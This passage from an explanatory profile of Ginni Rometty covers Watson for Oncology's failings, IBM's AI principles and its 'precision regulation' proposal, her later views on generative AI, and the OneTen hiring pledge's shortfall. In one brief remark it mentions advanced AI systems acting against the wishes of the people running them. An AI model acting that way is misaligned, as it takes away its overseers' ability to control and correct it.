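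That complaint weakens one of her main arguments. At Davos she said doctors would trust Watson more if they knew that leading cancer centres had trained it. But a system trained by specialists in New York is likely to recommend what those specialists would do, given the drugs and insurance their patients have. Its advice may be unsuitable for a patient in Seoul even if the doctor there knows who trained it.

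Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told STAT that IBM should have had to prove the system safe and effective before hospitals used it. In July 2018 STAT reported that, according to internal IBM documents, specialists had found unsafe and incorrect recommendations, and the training had relied on a small number of invented patients. The use of invented patients is hard to reconcile with Rometty's account of training on real records with known outcomes. IBM replied that it had kept improving the product in response to customers and new medical evidence.

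Rometty rejected the charge of hype, telling journalists in 2019 that "we never overpromised", though she acknowledged that "the world was mesmerized by this idea". She said the whole industry had learned that AI does not work if a company just adds it to existing ways of working. Since leaving IBM, she has said that the company started with very hard problems and that the main obstacles were human, such as busy doctors who had no time to learn a new method.

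Some of this is convincing, and she had conceded at Davos that IBM started "with the hardest thing". But doctors being busy does not explain why the system was slow to learn new cancers or why its advice suited Americans best. Her denial is also hard to accept because she had told a Davos audience that such systems could solve some of "the world's most unsolvable problems", health care above all.

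In January 2022, a year after she retired, IBM agreed to sell the data and analysis businesses of Watson Health to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. The businesses are now a company called Merative. Under Rometty, IBM had spent roughly $4 billion buying health-data companies. IBM kept the Watson name for other products and has used a version of it, watsonx, for its AI software since 2023.

### The principles of 2017 and 2018

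Rometty returned to Davos in January 2017 after years away, mainly to talk about AI, and told the audience that it would not lead to a robot takeover (Zillman, 2017, *At Davos, IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Downplays Fears of a Robot Takeover*). That week she sent IBM's nearly 400,000 employees a policy letter, a step she called rare. In the previous one, IBM had promised not to use genetic tests against employees.

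The letter set out three principles. The purpose of AI is to extend what people can do, and people should stay in control of it. Companies should be open about when they use AI, who trained it and on what data. They should also help workers and students learn to use it. In its text, IBM also predicted that AI systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". Rometty disliked the term "artificial intelligence" because it suggested replacing people, and preferred "cognitive" or "augmented".

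IBM revised the list in 2018 and called it the Principles for Trust and Transparency. Its three headings were that AI should augment human intelligence, that data and insights belong to their creator, and that new technology must be transparent and explainable. Rometty had treated data ownership as part of transparency at Davos, but it was now a separate principle. The headings no longer mentioned consciousness.

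The first of these principles required the least of IBM. IBM's 2017 Corporate Responsibility Report linked it to retraining employees, and the company's later guidance, *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI*, says that people must remain responsible for decisions that AI supports. But an IBM speaker quoted by Techopedia said that the principle does not rule out automating some tasks. It is therefore unclear how many of a worker's tasks a company can automate before it has replaced the worker.

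The rule on data was more concrete. If a retailer trained Watson on its sales records, the retailer owned what Watson learned, and IBM could not use it to help a competitor. Rometty called this "a wedge issue" and said some rival systems worked the other way. But IBM's customers are companies, so the "creator" is usually a business. The principle protects a hospital against IBM but does not give patients a say in how the hospital uses their records.

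The principle of explainability affected how IBM designed its products, including the confidence scores and sources in Watson for Oncology. But the principle did not define what counted as an adequate explanation. From a list of journal articles, a doctor can see where a recommendation may have come from, but not why the system recommended one drug over another.

All of this was voluntary. IBM wrote the principles, interpreted them and decided whether it had kept them. The company also stood to gain from them, since a bank or hospital will not hand its records to a supplier it distrusts. Rometty acknowledged this openly, saying at Stanford in 2018, "Our license to operate was based on trust." An IBM brochure also quotes her as saying that "society will decide which companies it trusts". This commercial motive does not make IBM's promises false, but it may explain why the company was most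 specific about the data of its paying customers.

IBM also wrote the principles around systems that experts train for a single field and that advise professionals. The 2017 prediction about "independent agency" now looks wrong in one respect, because IBM and its competitors sell AI agents that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. IBM has extended the principles to watsonx without changing their basic commitments.

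IBM's official biography calls Rometty "the industry's leading voice on technology ethics", but this is praise from a former employer, and there is no obvious way to test it. She did take up the subject early, before Google published its own AI principles in June 2018.

### Precision regulation

In January 2020, shortly before announcing Rometty's successor, IBM proposed binding rules that it called "precision regulation". Governments would regulate each use of AI according to the harm it could do, not the underlying technology. Companies would assess the risk of each use and have stricter duties for riskier ones. IBM also wanted companies to appoint an official responsible for AI ethics, tell people when they were dealing with AI, explain its decisions and test it for bias. The proposal partly answered the objection that IBM's AI principles were voluntary.

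In *Former IBM CEO Talks Tech* (Liedtke, 2023), Rometty doubted that lawmakers understood AI and feared that they would lose its benefits while trying to prevent harm. If you see a doctor about a sore finger, she said, you don't want to lose your arm. She has also compared AI to a knife, which can do good or harm depending on who uses it.

The comparison works well for a system like Watson for Oncology, which is dangerous mainly because of where hospitals use it. It is less helpful for a general-purpose model, which thousands of companies may use in ways its developer never assessed. It also leaves out the possibility that a system will do something neither its maker nor its user intended. Use-based rules also suit IBM commercially, because IBM is mainly a supplier and much of the burden falls on the companies that apply the software. STAT reported in October 2017 that IBM, while Rometty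 was chief executive, had lobbied Congress to keep health software such as Watson largely outside the control of the US Food and Drug Administration, although diagnosis and treatment are among the uses that would face the strictest rules under precision regulation.

IBM has kept to the policy since she left. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, argued for it at a Senate hearing in 2023. In 2026 Krishna was still asking for a middle course, with government security reviews that take days or weeks (Fox Business, *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*).

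Krishna also decided to stop selling IBM's general-purpose facial recognition software, although that decision is sometimes counted as part of Rometty's record. He announced it in a letter to members of Congress in June 2020, when she was executive chairman, and opposed using such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. This went further than precision regulation required, since IBM gave up a whole product instead of only restricting how customers could use it.

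### Her statements since 2023

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, made Rometty more cautious. "I am a bit worried about that," she told Liedtke in spring 2023. She complained that it sounded authoritative when it was wrong. She thought the industry tended to celebrate a new technology and notice the harm later, and she wanted companies to be open about both the benefits and the harms from the start.

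In an undated interview with Goldman Sachs, Rometty said IBM had trained Watson to be careful with its answers and to examine its sources, whereas the newer tools collected whatever was public. "I'm really worried about the misinformation," she said, and she asked for guardrails and for watermarks to help people tell what was authentic. Given STAT's findings, Watson is a weak example of careful training, though her worry about confident errors was well founded. Still, her interviewer in Walker & Dunlop's *Leading positive change* (2023) reported that she expected generative AI to help in almost every part of business, provided that people came to trust it.

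In March 2025 she told Aurora Live, an events company, that rules for AI should be strict for uses such as health care and finance and lighter elsewhere. She praised the European Union's AI Act as an example of precision regulation. Most of the Act sorts uses by risk, but it also places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful models. In 2023 she had said that regulating the technology itself was impossible, so either she had softened her view or she was thinking only of the parts of the Act that regulate uses.

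In that interview she also suggested that companies should pay for the mistakes their AI makes. If "you'll be held financially responsible if it's wrong", she said, "I guarantee you'll put it in the right places." This is firmer than her position at IBM, where the 2017 and 2018 principles relied on companies to behave well. Liability gives them a reason to do so even when customers cannot inspect the system. It works best where someone can trace the harm to a company that can pay for it.

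Otherwise her views have changed little. She still says that AI should augment people, that lack of trust is the main obstacle and that governments should regulate its uses. The risks she names are error, bias, misinformation and damage to a company's reputation. She has made no known statement about the loss of control of advanced AI, meaning systems that act against the wishes of the people running them. Her closest statement is the 2017 principle that people should remain in control, which she presented with an assurance that AI would not become self-aware.

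## What has she done since leaving IBM?

Since leaving IBM, Rometty has spent much of her time persuading companies to hire people without four-year degrees, a cause she took up while running IBM. She says her mother's experience is the reason. When Rometty's father left, her mother had four children and had never had a paid job, but her studies at a community college led to office jobs. Rometty concluded that her mother had always had the ability and lacked only the opportunity, and that employers who insist on a degree turn away many people like her.

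### New collar jobs and P-TECH

At IBM, Rometty used the term "new collar" for skilled technology jobs, such as computer security, that require training but not a four-year degree. In late 2016 she wrote to President-elect Donald Trump to ask for his support, and noted that at some of IBM's American sites as many as a third of employees had no four-year degree. IBM then promised to hire 25,000 people in the United States over four years. The promise covered only hiring, so IBM could keep it while cutting other jobs.

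IBM also helped set up P-TECH schools, where teenagers can earn a high-school diploma and a two-year college degree for free within six years, with mentors and internships from local employers. The first opened in Brooklyn in September 2011, a few months before Rometty became chief executive, and the programme grew to more than 200 schools in over 20 countries while she ran IBM.

New York's P-TECH schools filled many places by lottery, which let the research organisation MDRC compare applicants who won a place with similar applicants who lost. MDRC reported in 2023 that P-TECH students were much more likely to take college courses and do internships while at school, but no more likely to finish high school. After seven years, more of them had a two-year degree, mainly because of gains among young men. This is good evidence that the schools help some students, but not much evidence about hiring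 people without degrees, because P-TECH works by helping students earn degrees.

Rometty also tied new collar jobs to AI. In 2019 she predicted that AI would change 100 percent of jobs within five to ten years. She meant that people would do their jobs differently, and she expected far fewer jobs to disappear. The forecast is hard to test, since almost any use of AI at work counts as a change. In *Stronger by Design*, SkillsRight's report on 2025, she and her co-chair Ken Frazier argued that skills now go out of date faster, so employers should look at what people can do and how well they learn. In the same report, SkillsRight's chief executive, Debbie Dyson, wrote that AI is taking over routine, administrative "and even technical tasks". If so, it may also take over some of the junior technology work that new collar programmes train people to do.

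### The OneTen pledge

Rometty launched OneTen in December 2020, her last month as IBM's executive chairman, with four other business leaders: Ken Frazier, then chief executive of the drug company Merck; Ken Chenault, who had run American Express; Charles Phillips, who had run the software company Infor; and Kevin Sharer, who had run the biotechnology company Amgen. Thirty-seven companies joined at the start, including Walmart, General Motors and IBM. They promised to "upskill, hire and promote 1 million Black Americans over the next 10 years", according to Bank of America's *Top Business Leaders Launch OneTen, Will Create 1 Million Jobs* (2020). The pledge was for people without four-year degrees, and the jobs had to pay enough to support a family.

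OneTen launched when many American companies were making promises about racial equality, seven months after a white police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, in Minneapolis. Rometty said that OneTen would help remove barriers that had kept Black Americans out of the middle class.

OneTen was announced as a plan to create a million jobs, but the pledge also counted promotions. The 50 companies that belonged by June 2021 already employed about 850,000 Black workers. Maurice Jones, OneTen's first chief executive, estimated that they would need to hire another 500,000 to reach the target (Green, 2021, *IBM, Merck and OneTen launch network to recruit and promote Black workers*). Promotions would have to supply the rest. The jobs were to pay $50,000 a year on average.

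OneTen planned programmes in about 25 metropolitan areas, each coordinated by a member company. IBM concentrated on training technology staff around Raleigh, North Carolina, and Whirlpool on manufacturing and customer service. Member companies also advertised jobs on OneTen's online marketplace and recruited through charities that train people for technical work. One of these charities, Per Scholas, trained a woman who had been working in a shop, and General Motors hired her to test the robots that build its vehicles.

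Some OneTen members changed their hiring a good deal. Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group, recruited door to door in its neighbourhood, and Delta Air Lines stopped requiring degrees even for pilots, according to OneTen's *Empowering the Future Workforce* (2023). By the end of 2023, Delta had dropped the requirement for more than 90 percent of its jobs, and Cleveland Clinic had hired or promoted roughly 3,000 people without degrees.

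### Progress towards a million

In December 2021 Jones reported that OneTen had produced 17,000 hires and 4,000 promotions. He wanted 75,000 more in 2022, and 100,000 to 150,000 a year by the end of 2023. He said in Employee Benefit News' *Group aiming to hire 1 million Black workers created 21,000 jobs* that the results were measurable and that it would be clear in the end whether OneTen had succeeded.

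| Date | Hires and promotions since the start | Added since the previous count | Total needed at an even pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 21,000 | 21,000 | 100,000 |
| End of 2022 | 88,000 | 67,000 | 200,000 |
| End of 2023 | 122,000 | 34,000 | 300,000 |
| End of 2024 | 158,000 | 36,000 | 400,000 |

After four years, OneTen had reached about 40 percent of the hires and promotions it would have needed by then on an even pace toward a million. It came close to Jones's goal for 2022, but the annual number then fell by half. At the 2024 rate, it would reach about 374,000 by the end of 2030. To reach a million by then, it would need about 140,000 a year, nearly four times as many as in 2024.

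The totals are cumulative. OneTen (2024) listed the 122,000 under "Key Achievements in 2023", although only 34,000 of them were new that year.

Promotions lagged furthest behind. By the end of 2023 members had reported 92,000 hires and 30,000 promotions, according to OneTen's *Toward a Skills-First Future* (2024), so promotions made up about a quarter of the total rather than the half implied by Jones's estimate. Promoting existing staff had looked easier than hiring, because up to 65 percent of members' 850,000 Black workers were in front-line jobs and OneTen considered them good candidates for better ones.

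OneTen's member companies do the counting. The total leaves out members that do not report, so the true number could be higher. But companies that have made a public promise have a reason to count generously, and OneTen's report on 2024, *Delivering a Skills-First Future*, mentions no outside audit.

It is also unclear how many of these people the companies would have hired or promoted anyway. Large employers hire constantly to replace people who leave. If one in ten of the 850,000 Black workers left each year and the companies replaced them with other Black workers, they would make 85,000 such hires a year without changing how they hire. Many of those hires would have degrees or earn too little to count, so this does not show that OneTen made no difference. But a total of 36,000 a year, including promotions, is small enough that ordinary hiring could account for much of it. To separate its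 own effect from ordinary hiring, OneTen would have to publish how many such hires its members made before 2020 or compare them with similar companies outside the coalition, and its published totals include neither.

OneTen's estimate of its "economic impact", $21 billion by the end of 2024, has the same weakness. OneTen multiplies the number of hires and promotions by an average wage and adjusts for people who leave. The result measures what the workers earned, not how much more they earned than they would have otherwise. Someone promoted from a $40,000 job to a $50,000 one would add the full $50,000 to the estimate.

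The report on 2025 gives no total for hires and promotions. Its most prominent cumulative figure, 152,000, appears to be the number of jobs posted on the online marketplace. It cannot be an updated count of hires and promotions, because it is lower than the previous year's count of 158,000. In their opening letter, Rometty and Frazier wrote that OneTen had first defined progress partly by how many people its members hired and promoted, and that such measures "remain essential". The missing total is hard to reconcile with that statement. The organisation instead highlighted 81,000 jobs that it had identified as ones that might not need a degree requirement, and Dyson wrote of better tools and more precise matching of candidates to jobs. These may help employers, but they do not show how many people got work.

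### From Black workers to all workers without degrees

OneTen widened its aim in stages. In its report on 2022, published in August 2023, it still described the goal as a million Black workers, though Dyson also wrote of "Black talent and others". By September 2024, its standard description of itself read "one million Black individuals, and others", and the announcement of that year's report opened with a million careers for people without four-year degrees, whatever their race. The April 2026 announcement of its new name did not mention Black workers, and Frazier spoke in it of "all overlooked talent".

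The later totals may therefore include people the original pledge did not cover. OneTen did not break down the 158,000 by race, so the number of Black workers could be lower than that, and progress towards the 2020 pledge could be slower than the table suggests.

The change followed legal and political pressure. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in university admissions, and OneTen then drew a lot of criticism for its focus on Black workers, according to Chief, a network for women executives. Other companies were retreating too. American employers had more than 20,000 diversity staff by early 2023, more than double the number five years before, but then faced a backlash from activists, lawyers and officials, according to OPB's *Corporate America's retreat from DEI has cut thousands of jobs* (2025). Dyson wrote in the report on 2023 that the new climate had compelled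 "organizations like ours to adapt". In October 2024 she told a conference that the intention behind diversity work mattered more than its name, Fortune (2024) reported.

Dyson defends the wider aim by arguing that removing a degree requirement helps everyone who lacks a degree, and that Black workers lack one more often. They do, but the difference is modest. By OneTen's own figures, 72 percent of Black adults have no four-year degree, compared with 62 percent of all American adults. A company that drops the requirement and otherwise ignores race will therefore help many more people who are not Black. The wider aim is worthwhile and fits Rometty's story about her mother better than the original aim did, but it is not what the founders promised in 2020.

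SkillsRight gives a different reason for its new name. It says many employers now accept the idea of hiring for skills and need practical help. Rometty said the name reflected a move from "convening and commitment-building" to "end-to-end workforce solutions". This may well be part of the reason, since employers do struggle to put the idea into practice. But the explanation leaves out the pressure that Dyson had described two years earlier. The old name also referred to the target of one million people in ten years, which the organisation was far from meeting, and the new name removes that reminder.

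In September 2026 SkillsRight, still a nonprofit, announced that it had bought the technology of hellohive, a recruiting company (SkillsRight, 2026). SkillsRight offers employers labour-market data, training for managers and software that rewrites job descriptions to remove needless degree requirements. It did not disclose in the announcement what employers pay for these.

SkillsRight corrected the renaming announcement on the day it came out. The corrected version has a notice of updates "throughout" but does not list them. A copy on a local newspaper's website has no such notice but appears to have the same wording, so it is not clear what SkillsRight changed.

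### Whether employers change whom they hire

In a 2025 survey by OneTen and the polling company Ipsos, 86 percent of hiring managers viewed skills-first hiring favourably, but only about a third said that their teams applied it consistently. They blamed a lack of training and tools, the difficulty of assessing skills and the fear of hiring the wrong person. The true share may be lower than a third, because the managers were describing their own practice and people tend to judge themselves generously.

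Dropping degree requirements has had little effect on hiring overall, according to *Skills-Based Hiring*, a 2024 paper by Matt Sigelman, Joseph Fuller and Alex Martin, published by the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School. In jobs where large employers had dropped the requirement, the share of new recruits without a degree rose by only about 3.5 percentage points. Because few jobs had changed their requirements, this affected fewer than 1 in 700 hires nationwide. About 45 percent of the companies had changed their advertisements but not whom they hired. Another 37 percent did hire noticeably more people without degrees, so the policy can work when companies act on it.

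OneTen's goal was for half of its members' job listings not to require a degree. In 2021 only about 12 percent met that standard. In the report on 2024, Rometty and Frazier wrote that more than half of members' open jobs "can be filled using a skills-first approach". Those jobs could go to people without degrees, but the figure doesn't show who got them, and the research suggests that people without degrees often get far fewer jobs than are open to them.

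### *Good Power* and her other posts

Rometty's 2023 book, *Good Power*, is part memoir and part management advice. It argues that power is not bad in itself, and that leaders can use it to make difficult changes while treating people with respect and accepting imperfect progress. The book moves from changing one's own life to changing an organisation and then society, and its main example of changing society is hiring for skills. Her principles include serving other people, persuading them to believe in a change, and deciding what must change and what must endure. The book is more useful on how to win support for a change than on what to do when people's interests conflict, as the interests of shareholders and employees did when IBM bought back shares while cutting jobs.

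She joined the board of the bank JPMorgan Chase in 2020 and has also served on the board of Cargill, the agricultural company. Cargill was a founding member of OneTen, and The Columbian's *Ex-Merck CEO Ken Frazier and his coalition of business leaders* lists JPMorgan Chase among the members. She has also advised Teneo, a consulting firm that helped with OneTen's launch, and served as a trustee of the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation in Washington.

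Her longest-standing connection of this kind is with Memorial Sloan Kettering, the cancer hospital whose specialists trained Watson for Oncology. She was already on the hospital's board while IBM was selling the system.
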